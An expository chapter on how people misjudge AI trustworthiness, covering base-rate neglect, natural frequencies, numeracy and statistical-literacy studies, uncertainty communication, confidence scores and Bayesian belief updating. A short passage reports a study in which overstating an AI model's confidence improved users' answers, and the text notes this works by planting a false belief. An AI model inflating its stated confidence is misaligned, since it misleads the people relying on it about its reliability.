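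Psychologists usually test numeracy with short word problems. Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues used three in a 1997 study of how well women understood the benefits of mammograms. Two of these were to work out how many heads to expect in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, and how many of 1,000 people would win a lottery if each had a 1 per cent chance. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore used an 11-item scale that they credit to Schwartz and colleagues, though Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer added most of its questions in 2001.

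Tests of statistical literacy cover more topics than numeracy tests do. The Basic Literacy in Statistics scale has 37 questions on topics such as graphs, sampling, hypothesis tests and which conclusions a study supports. Someone can be good with percentages and still not know whether a result from one group of patients applies to another. Judging an AI system from published figures often takes both skills.

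### What 90 per cent accuracy means for one alarm

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to screen 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. The *base rate*, the share of people who have the disease, is 1 per cent. The system has a *sensitivity* of 90 per cent, so it raises an alarm for 90 of the 100 people who are ill. Its *specificity* is also 90 per cent, so it clears 8,910 of the 9,900 healthy people and raises a false alarm for the other 990.

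| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alarm | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The *positive predictive value*, or the share of alarms that are correct, is 90 ÷ 1,080, which is only 8.3 per cent. Someone who starts from the percentages can get the same result with Bayes' rule:

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

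= (0.01 × 0.9) ÷ [(0.01 × 0.9) + (0.99 × 0.1)] = 0.009 ÷ 0.108 = 0.083

Most of the alarms are false because there are 99 healthy people for every ill one. Giving this fact too little weight is called *base-rate neglect*. A common form is mistaking the sensitivity for the positive predictive value, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* cites evidence that even physicians do this.

A truster who makes this mistake expects 90 per cent of alarms to be right. On Bauer's scale, her estimate P_A is 0.90 and the true probability P_B is 0.083, so the gap is +0.82. If she also expects 90 per cent of all-clears to be right, her estimate is too low. The true share is 8,910 ÷ 8,920, or 99.9 per cent, so the gap is −0.10. The same mistake therefore makes her trust the system's alarms far too much and its all-clears slightly too little. Physicians can also misjudge how much more informative one kind of AI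 result is than the other.

Overall accuracy is even less informative here. The system gets 9,000 of the 10,000 people right, so it is 90 per cent accurate. A program that always answered "healthy" would be 99 per cent accurate but would never find anyone who was ill, and a buyer who compared the two on accuracy alone would choose it.

The positive predictive value also changes with the place where people use the system, even if the software stays the same:

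| Base rate | Correct alarms per 10,000 people | False alarms per 10,000 people | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |

A developer who tests the system on equal numbers of ill and healthy people will find that 90 per cent of its alarms are right. In a hospital where only 1 per cent of people are ill, the share will be far smaller. A buyer can therefore be misled even by an honest developer, and can avoid the error only by knowing to ask about the base rate.

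### Counts instead of percentages

In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed that people solve such problems more easily when the information comes as *natural frequencies*, counts that preserve the base rate. The screening example then reads: Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill. Of these, 90 get an alarm. Of the 9,900 who are healthy, 990 also get an alarm. How many of those with an alarm are ill?

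The reader only has to add 90 and 990 and work out what share of the total the 90 make up. Percentages make this harder because each one refers to a different group. The 90 per cent sensitivity is a share of the ill and the 10 per cent false-alarm rate is a share of the healthy, so the reader can't tell from these two figures that the healthy group is 99 times as large. The counts 90 and 990 already take that difference in size into account.

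Later research has confirmed that natural frequencies help people without instruction, and short courses on converting percentages into counts also help. But *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which 76 per cent of participants, including some medical professionals, still could not calculate the positive predictive value.

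Schulz and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 167 medical students and 162 psychology students in Germany. The trial compared natural frequencies with odds rather than with percentages. In the screening example, the odds that a person is ill are 100 to 9,900. The *likelihood ratio* of an alarm is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, or 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. Multiplying the odds by 9 gives 900 to 9,900, or 1 to 11. That is a probability of 1 in 12, the same 8.3 per cent as before.

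The students worked on a similar problem in both formats, in random order. A virus infected 10 in 1,000 people, and a test detected 8 of those 10 and gave false positives for 95 of the other 990. With natural frequencies, 36.2 per cent of the students correctly answered that 8 of the 103 people who tested positive were infected, compared with 21.6 per cent with odds. The most common mistake with natural frequencies, which 29 students made, was again to report the sensitivity. The medical students did clearly better with natural frequencies than with odds, but the difference among the psychology students was small enough to be chance.

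The result reversed when the students had to work out how many people were infected among those who tested positive twice. With odds, they only had to multiply by the likelihood ratio again, but with natural frequencies they had to turn "95 out of 990" back into a percentage and apply it to the 95 people who remained. Only 4.9 per cent got the answer with natural frequencies, compared with 10.6 per cent with odds. So no format is best for every question, and both success rates are very low for people who will soon be interpreting tests or research for a living.

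The calculation for two tests also assumes that their errors are independent. An AI system run twice on the same scan would usually repeat any error it made the first time, so a second alarm would add little evidence, however convincing it looked.

Schulz and colleagues also asked the students how accurate they thought the test was. The median rating on a slider was 8 when the students saw the figures as odds and −12 when they saw them as natural frequencies. Every student rated the same test in both formats, so differences between tests or between students can't explain the gap. Perhaps the test sounds more impressive when a positive result raises the odds of infection "eightfold" than when it produces 95 false positives beside 8 correct ones. The trial shows that a change of format can alter perceived trustworthiness while actual trustworthiness stays fixed. It doesn't establish which rating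 was closer to the truth, because the slider had no correct position. The students found the natural frequencies easier to understand, which is a weak reason to prefer the rating they gave in that format.

Natural frequencies also have a practical drawback, because the counts are right for only one base rate. A developer can print sensitivity and specificity in a manual, and those figures may hold fairly well in many hospitals. With natural frequencies, somebody in each hospital has to find the local base rate and redo the table. Even then, a patient with symptoms or a family history belongs to a different group from the average person the hospital screens.

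### An AI that learned the wrong base rate

An AI system can also get base rates wrong if one disease is far more common in its training data than in the population. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* includes an experiment on unbalanced training data, in which people who might neglect base rates received advice from such a system.

The researchers trained two models to distinguish the common cold, influenza and dengue fever by their symptoms. One learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other from data that was about 90 per cent dengue. The second model was 95.0 per cent accurate on its training data but only 73.2 per cent accurate on a balanced set of new cases. The first model scored 82.8 per cent on its training data and 81.9 per cent on the new cases. Anyone who saw only the training accuracy would pick the worse model, because a model can score well on data that is mostly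 dengue by usually answering "dengue".

The 46 participants, all in the United Kingdom, learned that the cold is the most common human disease, that influenza is common, and that dengue is very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. They then diagnosed 60 invented patients with the help of each model, answering once before the advice and once after it. The researchers chose the cases so that both models were right exactly half the time, and used only symptoms that don't clearly point to one disease.

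Before receiving any advice, participants chose influenza about as often as a cold, and chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. The paper counts only the first result as base-rate neglect, since people did choose dengue less often than a cold. That seems generous to the participants, because when the symptoms fit all three diseases, someone who made full use of the information would hardly ever diagnose dengue, which had six local cases on the whole continent.

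Advice from the balanced model reduced the odds of answering "dengue" rather than "cold" by about 21 per cent, while advice from the unbalanced model increased them by about 58 per cent. As people worked with the unbalanced model, they also chose dengue more and more often before seeing its recommendation. With the balanced model, they chose it less and less often. They seem to have absorbed the disease frequency implied by each model's advice.

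Participants nevertheless rejected most of the unbalanced model's good advice. Their relative AI reliance was 0.12 with the unbalanced model and 0.55 with the balanced one. Their relative self-reliance was higher with the unbalanced model, at 0.75 compared with 0.58. The researchers suggest that people noticed that the model kept answering "dengue" and stopped following its advice, even when it was right.

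Participants may instead have rejected the diagnosis because they knew that dengue was very rare, which was a good reason to reject it. Rejecting it counted as under-reliance only because the researchers drew the patients from a data set with equal numbers of the three diseases, which contradicted the base rates they had given participants. Someone who took those rates seriously and always answered "cold" would have got most of the cases wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence that skewed advice changes people's sense of what is common than that it makes their reliance less sensible. The researchers also gave participants a numeracy test but kept the results for a possible later study, so the paper doesn't show whether numerate people resisted the skewed advice better.

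### Whether numerate people judge AI more accurately

*AI, Numeracy, and Social Mobility* (Tuckett-Jones, Rangarajan and Bishop, 2026) calls numeracy "a foundational condition for critical AI engagement". It argues that because chatbots produce likely answers rather than verified ones, users need a grasp of probability and a sense of scale to notice when an answer is implausible. The think tank Policy Connect published the report for the National Numeracy Leadership Council, a group of businesses that promotes numeracy, with support from the accounting firm KPMG UK. Its sponsors therefore had an interest in finding that numeracy matters.

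The polling company Ipsos surveyed British adults for the report in April 2026. Of the 1,958 respondents who had heard of any AI tools, 56 per cent thought the tools' answers could be trusted to be accurate and 36 per cent did not. Only 25 per cent agreed that people need good numeracy skills to use AI tools, while 42 per cent thought they need good literacy skills. In the highest social grades, 35 per cent agreed that numeracy was needed, compared with 18 per cent in the lowest.

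Tuckett-Jones and colleagues call this level of trust a cause for concern, and cite an evaluation by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union that found significant problems in 45 per cent of AI assistants' answers about the news. But the survey question named no tool or task, and people may be right to trust a chatbot to draft letters but wrong to trust it for news. The poll shows that most people don't think of AI as a matter of numbers. To find out whether those people misjudge AI more than others do, a study would have to measure their numeracy and compare their trust with how trustworthy the system is known to be.

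Logg and colleagues' first experiment comes closer. In it, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Half learned that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and the other half that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true. The real weight was 164 pounds, so moving further towards the advice would usually make a guess more accurate.

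Among people who thought the advice came from an algorithm, those with higher numeracy gave it more weight (r = 0.21, p = 0.037). Among those who thought it came from other people, the correlation was −0.12, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.225). More numerate people therefore made better use of the algorithm in this experiment.

This doesn't show that numerate people were better at judging the advice. If numeracy had helped people recognise good advice, it should have done so in both groups, because both saw the same number and a numerate person has good reason to respect an average of many guesses. The correlation appeared only when the advice was described as coming from an "algorithm". A simpler explanation is that numerate people have a higher opinion of algorithms in general, which helped them here because the advice was off by one pound. If the algorithm's estimate had been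 190 pounds, the same attitude would have made their answers worse. An experiment would have to include bad advice as well as good to separate the two explanations. The correlation is also small, since numeracy accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in weight on advice, and it was one of several that the researchers checked.

Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, studied the question on a much larger scale, with 1,921 people from 20 countries. They recruited participants through social media, and most were young, with an average age of 26. Each participant answered 14 questions from the Basic Literacy in Statistics scale and read 12 short scenarios about algorithms. Six scenarios covered low-stakes tasks, such as recommending restaurants, clothes or music and sorting email. The other six covered high-stakes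 tasks, such as supporting court decisions, selecting job applicants, braking a driverless car and deciding which patients get care first.

After each scenario, participants rated from 0 to 5 how likely they were to trust the algorithm regularly and to recommend it to others. Some scenarios included a one-sentence explanation, such as that the restaurant app's algorithm "relies on clustering learning methods and has shown a high predictability accuracy". The effect of statistical literacy differed sharply between the two kinds of scenario. The slopes below, calculated from the paper's coefficients, are the predicted differences in rating between someone who answered every literacy question correctly and someone who answered none correctly.

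| | With the explanation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | −0.60 | −0.58 |
| Low stakes | +0.62 | +0.25 |

People who knew more statistics trusted algorithms less for serious decisions and more for trivial ones. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues conclude that statistical literacy lets people evaluate algorithms critically. On their account, statistically literate people know that a model with a good average record can fail badly in an individual case or repeat the biases in its data, and they care more about these risks when the outcome matters.

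The study can't support that conclusion, because it measured how much people trusted the algorithms and not whether their trust was accurate. The algorithms were imaginary and had no error rates, so treating lower trust as critical thinking assumes that the software doesn't deserve more. If the hiring software were excellent, the sceptics would be misjudging it, and if the restaurant app were poor, literate people would be trusting it too much.

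The ratings may reflect how much people required of the algorithms rather than how trustworthy they thought the algorithms were. In Schlicker and colleagues' model, the threshold for relying on a system rises with the risks. Two people could both expect the braking software to work 99 per cent of the time, and the one who thinks harder about the remaining 1 per cent could still give it a lower rating. Statistical literacy might then affect the threshold but not perceived trustworthiness. The difference between the high-stakes and low-stakes results may also be due to the subjects of the scenarios rather than the stakes. The low-stakes scenarios were mostly about personal taste, while many of the high-stakes ones involved judging people.

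The explanation had no overall effect on trust, but it did make trust rise more steeply with literacy in the low-stakes scenarios. This counts slightly against the idea that literate people are more critical. The explanation was a sentence that named a statistical technique and claimed high accuracy, without giving a figure or evidence. Perhaps people who recognised the technique found this reassuring. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that the jargon may have been too hard for many participants.

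People's self-reported familiarity with data, algorithms and AI mattered far more than their knowledge of statistics. Each extra point on the five-point familiarity scale went with a rating about 0.55 points higher, and the predicted difference between the ends of the scale was 2.7 points. Some of this may come from people who place every slider far to the right. But if the relationship is real, feeling familiar with these subjects affects trust several times as strongly as tested knowledge does, even though it is a much poorer guide to whether a system works.

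Studies that teach people about AI offer better evidence than studies of existing numeracy that education can make trust more accurate. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes work by Chiang and Yin in which training about machine learning made people more discerning without making them more trusting overall. Participants relied on models that performed well and held back when outputs were uncertain or flawed. The training covered how such models behave rather than arithmetic or probability.

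The same paper cites a survey of teachers in several countries. Teachers who understood AI better reported "more calibrated trust", in that they saw both more benefits and more concerns. But a mixed opinion can still be inaccurate, for example when the system is excellent and warrants few concerns.

### Trust in numbers as such

People can use some numerical evidence without much numeracy. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), 196 people saw percentage accuracy figures for two models and trusted the higher-scoring one more, by a clear margin. But comparing two percentages only requires knowing which is larger, and it misleads people when the worse system has the larger figure, as with the program that always answers "healthy".

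Numbers can also raise trust when the reader learns nothing from them. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of rolling boulders and flowing lava. The robots behaved identically except in how they "thought out loud". One gave reasons in ordinary language, another used ordinary language without reasons, and the third displayed only numbers.

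The numbers were Q-values, a learning program's estimates of how much reward each available action will eventually bring. They show which action the program rates highest but not why. Participants did not know what the numbers were or which number belonged to which action, so the display was close to meaningless to them. Ehsan and Riedl still found that it raised people's trust and their opinion of the robot's intelligence, whether or not they had a background in AI.

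The two groups had different reasons. People with an AI background associated mathematics with logical thinking, and one said it had "an aura of intelligence". Many of them admitted they couldn't make sense of the numbers but expected to be able to use them later, for instance to diagnose a fault, although Q-values would have been little help with that. People without an AI background concluded the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't understand it.

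Jacovi, Miller and colleagues would call this trust unwarranted, since the robots' abilities were the same and only the display differed. The researchers had not meant to mislead anyone, and they point out that a dishonest designer could exploit the effect with invented figures. Their short paper illustrates the pattern with quotations but does not measure its size. Even so, the trained group knew enough to find the numbers plausible and did not notice that they had no way of interpreting them, which is a good reason not to assume that technical training protects people from being impressed by numbers.

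### Saying how uncertain a figure is

An accuracy figure is an estimate. If a system gets 90 of 100 test cases right, its long-run accuracy might easily be 85 or 94 per cent, and an honest developer would say so. Developers may hesitate to do this because they expect people to lose trust in any figure reported as uncertain.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 participants. The numbers were about public affairs and not AI. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat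 higher or lower".

On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Only the verbal statement made a statistically significant difference. Across the first four experiments combined, a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal statement by 0.55. Trust in the source of the number hardly changed with a range (−0.03) and fell slightly with a verbal statement (−0.21).

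In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, readers of an article about the labour market saw the unemployment rate as 3.9 per cent, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9 per cent with a range from 3.7 to 4.1. The range made the figure seem somewhat less certain to readers, but it had no detectable effect on their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. On its own, the word "estimated" had no noticeable effect even on how certain the figure seemed.

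Describing uncertainty in words reduces trust more than giving a range does, perhaps partly because the words are less precise. The range in the first experiment put the unemployment figure within about 5 per cent of the truth, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" sets no limit. It may therefore be sensible for a reader to trust the verbal version less.

Van der Bles and colleagues regard the small effects as good news for people who want to be open about uncertainty. The effects are good news for trust in the source, but less clearly good for the accuracy of trust, because people should have less confidence in an uncertain number. The third experiment included a report that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The true fall might have been almost nothing or nearly twice the headline figure, yet the range had practically no effect on trust in the number.

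In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues varied the amount of uncertainty, using ranges half as wide and twice as wide as the original, with matching verbal statements. The amount did not significantly affect how uncertain people thought the number was, and had only a small, irregular effect on how much they trusted it. People noticed the uncertainty but seem not to have registered how much there was. The researchers suggest that without context, readers couldn't tell whether a range was wide or narrow. A developer might therefore do better to add a comparison, such as saying that a new system's range is twice as wide as that of the system it replaces.

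Some uncertainty can't be expressed as a range because it concerns the quality of the evidence. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, gave people in the United Kingdom an estimate of how many of those who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. Some participants also read that the quality of the underlying evidence was high, low or uncertain, while others read nothing about it. The three studies had 6,489 participants in total.

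People who read that the quality of the evidence was low or uncertain found the information less trustworthy and were less inclined to use it. Those who read nothing about the quality responded about as favourably as those who read that it was high. Adding a reason, such as disagreement between experts, did not change these effects.

This differs somewhat from Pfeuffer's experiment on trustworthiness labels, where people treated unlabelled products as average. But in both cases, silence helps whoever has the worst evidence. A company that admits its AI system has had only weak testing will lose trust, while a competitor with equally weak evidence can say nothing and keep it. Voluntary disclosure is therefore unlikely to close the gap between trust and trustworthiness, since companies whose systems people overestimate have the least reason to disclose.

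### Confidence scores from an AI

AI systems can also give a confidence level with each answer, which might help people tell right advice from wrong, the task they find hardest. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence agreed with it more when it was right and relied on it less when it was wrong. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence had no significant effect.

Other results are less encouraging. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an experiment in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but were not enough to improve the decisions people and AI made together. It also cites Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that a model's stated confidence had very little influence on trust compared with its stated and observed accuracy. People may still learn how reliable a system's confidence scores are if they get feedback on many cases.

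The paper also mentions a study in which overstating a model's confidence made people's final answers more accurate. This makes sense if people would otherwise follow good advice too rarely, as they did in Berger and colleagues' datasets, because the exaggeration leads them to rely more on an AI that is usually right. But it works by giving people a false belief about the system, and would do harm if they used an AI that was less accurate than they were.

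A chatbot's confidence is harder to express because its answer may contain several claims and steps of reasoning, some much less certain than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested expressing confidence at three levels of detail with 192 people, none of whom worked in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of answers from GPT-4o mini, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed. Four of its eight answers were wrong.

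One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each. The last group saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded in red. Everyone could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

None of the uncertainty displays made people more accurate. The share of correct answers was 65.7 per cent when no uncertainty was shown and between 61.7 and 64.8 per cent when it was, and the differences were not statistically significant.

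Shading individual words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4 to 73.0 per cent of cases. Agreement rose both when the AI was right (from about 83 to 89 per cent) and when it was wrong (from about 52 to 57 per cent). Perhaps people took the unshaded words as confirmed. If so, they misread the shading, which reflected how likely the model was to choose a particular word rather than how likely a claim was to be true. A model can split its probability between two synonyms in a true statement, or assign high probability to the words of a common misconception.

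The diagram of arguments did not increase agreement, but people who saw it checked less for themselves. They clicked on links in 31.8 per cent of cases and searched the web in 24.7 per cent, compared with 55.7 and 34.2 per cent for people who saw no uncertainty. They were also less confident in their final answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to assess the answer without outside sources. However, its scores came from the same model whose answer was in doubt, so they were not an independent check, and such models are often overconfident when they are wrong. In this experiment, checking less did not measurably reduce accuracy, possibly because laypeople gained little from checking on questions this hard. One participant who reported verifying the answers carefully and feeling very confident got half of them wrong.

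## Prior beliefs and experience

Two people can read the same test results correctly and still disagree about a system because they started with different beliefs about it. Zhu and colleagues name prior beliefs and experience as the second source of the gap between trust and trustworthiness. A *prior* is what a person believes about a system before seeing evidence on it. A prior can keep someone from an accurate estimate even when they are not prejudiced and reason well.

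### Same evidence, different starting points

Suppose a system is right 75 per cent of the time, but nobody knows this yet. Anna has had good results from similar systems and expects this one to be right 90 per cent of the time. Ben has little idea what to expect and guesses 50 per cent. They both watch the system answer ten questions, and it gets seven right.

What they should now believe depends on how firmly they held their first estimates. Statisticians often represent such beliefs with a *beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible a person finds each possible accuracy between 0 and 1. Two numbers determine its shape. The first works like a count of right answers the person has already seen, and the second like a count of wrong ones.

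Anna's prior is Beta(18, 2), as if she had already seen 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Its mean is 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90. Ben's is Beta(2, 2), as if he had seen two of each, and its mean is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50. Anna's prior is much firmer because it is based on the equivalent of 20 answers, while Ben's is based on only 4. Her curve has a narrow peak, and under her prior there is a 92 per cent chance that the accuracy is above 0.8. His curve is low and spread across the whole scale, and under his prior that chance is only 10 per cent.

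Bayes' rule tells them how to revise these priors. With a beta distribution, they only have to add the real answers to the imaginary ones:

- Anna moves to Beta(18 + 7, 2 + 3) = Beta(25, 5), with a mean of 25 ÷ 30 = 0.83.
- Ben moves to Beta(2 + 7, 2 + 3) = Beta(9, 5), with a mean of 9 ÷ 14 = 0.64.

Anna now overestimates the system by 0.08 and Ben underestimates it by 0.11, even though both took account of every answer and calculated correctly. Ben moved about twice as far as Anna because the 10 real answers outnumber his 4 imaginary ones but not her 20. Each new estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the share of right answers seen. The weight on the prior is the number of imaginary answers divided by the total number of answers, both imaginary and real, which is 20 ÷ 30 for Anna and 4 ÷ 14 for Ben.

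If they had seen 100 answers instead, 75 of them right, the weight on Anna's prior would have fallen to 20 ÷ 120, or one sixth, and the two would nearly agree:

| | Prior | After 7 right out of 10 | After 75 right out of 100 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Enough evidence corrects even a firm prior, but low priors may last longer than high ones because people who expect little of a system may stop using it before they collect that evidence. Suppose that Anna and Ben will each use a system only if they think it is right at least 70 per cent of the time. After ten answers, Ben's estimate is below 70 per cent, so he stops using it and never sees the other ninety. Anna's estimate is still high enough, so she carries on and gradually learns that she was too optimistic.

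The calculation assumes that the system has the same chance of being right on every question. If a software update changes that chance, the old answers become misleading, and someone who has seen thousands of them will be slow to notice. Bayes' rule also doesn't determine where a prior should come from, so Anna's calculation would have been the same if her 90 per cent had come from an advertisement.

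### Learning from a particular system

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people revise their beliefs in this way. The researchers gave 240 people in the United States a simulated AI assistant for three tasks of ten questions each: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant to be right on 30 per cent of the grammar questions, 60 per cent of the travel questions and 90 per cent of the picture questions, and varied the order of the tasks.

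On each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

To compare these estimates with Bayes' rule, the researchers needed to know how firm each person's prior was. At the start of each task, they asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. Someone like Ben would say 0.60 and 0.40, because one more answer would take him to 3 ÷ 5 or 2 ÷ 5. Someone like Anna would say about 0.90 and 0.86. The researchers could therefore judge people against their own stated priors, without counting them as irrational just for having firm ones.

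Participants updated their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required (0.52 of the step). At that rate, Anna would be at 0.87 after the ten answers instead of 0.83, and Ben at 0.57 instead of 0.64. They would still be about 0.3 apart, whereas perfect updating would have brought them within 0.2 of each other.

The true shortfall may be smaller than that. People probably answer hypothetical questions about their future beliefs rather carelessly, and random errors in the estimated Bayesian step would make their response to it look weaker than it is. The strictest quality check left only 3,430 updates from the experiment's 7,200 trials. With looser checks, which let in more careless answers, the measured response fell slightly, to between 0.47 and 0.49. Measurement error would produce such a drop, but this one is too small to prove that it did.

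Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Those who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next one about 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because they think a rational person would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict, since the assistant was the same each time and participants couldn't know that the researchers had set its accuracy separately for each of the three tasks. An assistant's poor record in grammar is some evidence, though perhaps not much, that its travel plans will also be poor.

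Carrying expectations over from one task to another can still mislead people badly. Someone who has just watched the assistant answer nine out of ten picture questions correctly will expect too much of its grammar. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, and continued to expect this after seeing evidence against it.

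These beliefs affected whether people handed questions to the AI. In an analysis that included both beliefs about the AI and self-confidence, a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy raised the odds of handing over a question by about a fifth, while 10 more points of self-confidence lowered them by about a seventh. Participants had unusually good conditions for learning because they saw the right answer after every question. People who use a chatbot to plan a holiday may never find out whether a different plan would have been better, so their prior beliefs probably last longer.

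### What people expect before they have used a system

Some people expect more of machines than others do. Biswas and colleagues measured participants' general tendency to trust automation on a five-point scale, and each extra point was associated with a prior about 8 points higher out of 100. Everyone had the same assistant, so this difference came from the participants rather than the software.

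A label can also change people's expectations. In Logg and colleagues' experiment on guessing a person's weight, people moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they believed the same advice came from other people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then saw advice of 163 would move to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second.

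Logg and colleagues call this *algorithm appreciation*, the opposite of *algorithm aversion*. They found it again when people forecast the chart positions of songs, giving advice a weight of 0.37 if it came from an algorithm and 0.21 if it came from people. They found it even when people predicted how much a stranger would enjoy a date (0.38 and 0.26). The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the academics expected people to give human advice more weight, by 0.14, so the people who studied algorithm aversion evidently had a strong prior belief in it.

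People can prefer an algorithm to a person and still trust it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have given the person's estimate about as much weight as their own, 0.5, and the algorithm's a weight of about 1. They gave the person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, which were too low by 0.26 and 0.66 respectively.

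People's preference for a statistical model also depends on whose estimate it is compared with. When Logg and colleagues let people choose which estimate would determine their bonus, 88 per cent chose the model's over another participant's, but only 66 per cent chose it over their own. These people had not yet seen the model make a mistake, and seeing one can change their preference.

Expectations also vary with the task. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) reviewed 120 articles in *Advice from artificial intelligence*. They describe a study in which people preferred a human adviser for recognising the emotion in a photograph and an AI for doing sums. Some studies find that people use AI advice and others that people discount it, and they suggest that this difference may come from how researchers introduce the adviser.

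Researchers can also *prime* people by giving them a belief about a system before they use it. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) cites a 2023 study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, which found that priming could make an AI seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, in which people solved word puzzles. Some believed that an AI was adapting the puzzles to help them, but no AI was involved, and the puzzles were equally difficult for everyone. Those who believed they had AI help expected to do better, and they kept this belief after finishing the puzzles.

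Anna and Ben could correct their priors because they saw which answers were right. A person who solves a puzzle with an imaginary helper can't see how she would have done without it, so her experience gives her little reason to revise her prior. A warning may not help much either, since *AI enhances our performance* (2023) found that the placebo effect persisted despite negative descriptions of the AI.

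### Expectations carried over from human abilities

Most people have far more practice at judging other people than at judging AI. They know that someone who can solve a difficult equation can almost certainly add two numbers, and that someone who can't add will probably fail at algebra. An AI may not follow this pattern. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) uses the term *human projection* for the assumption that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI.

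They tested the idea with 414 school mathematics problems, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, which newer models have long surpassed, answered 82 per cent correctly, compared with 67 per cent for people. It did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard.

The researchers then paid participants for accurate predictions of performance. For a problem that 10 percentage points more people got wrong, participants lowered their estimate for a randomly chosen person by about 6.5 points and their estimate for ChatGPT by about 3.2 points. The right adjustment for ChatGPT was roughly zero, so participants allowed for only part of the difference between humans and AI.

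Projection also distorted what participants learned. They lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one. These inferences would be sensible about a person, but ChatGPT's failure on an easy problem was no worse a sign of its ability than failure on a hard one.

Someone who reasons like this will tend to use an AI for everything or for nothing, because they take success at one task as proof of general ability. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people assign 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI and see whether their choice had been right. Then they made a final choice for each of two kinds of problem:

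| Final choice | Success on easy problems | Success on hard problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans for both | 78% | 23% | 50.5% |
| AI for both | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Humans for easy, AI for hard | 78% | 66% | 72% |

Half the participants used an AI that had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. The other half used one that the researchers presented as a "black box", with everything that made it seem human removed. With the humanlike version, 34 per cent of people chose the AI for both kinds of problem and 55 per cent made the best choice. With the black box, 15 per cent chose the AI for both and 73 per cent made the best choice.

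The researchers chose success rates that would tempt people to overuse the AI, so the 34 per cent figure doesn't show how common the mistake is elsewhere. They also changed several features at once, so we can't tell which mattered. Still, a humanlike manner, which usually raises trust, seems to have made people's trust less accurate here by encouraging the wrong comparison.

Projection can also make people reject a good system. Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website, mostly gives useful answers but sometimes misunderstands the question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents some of its failures. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

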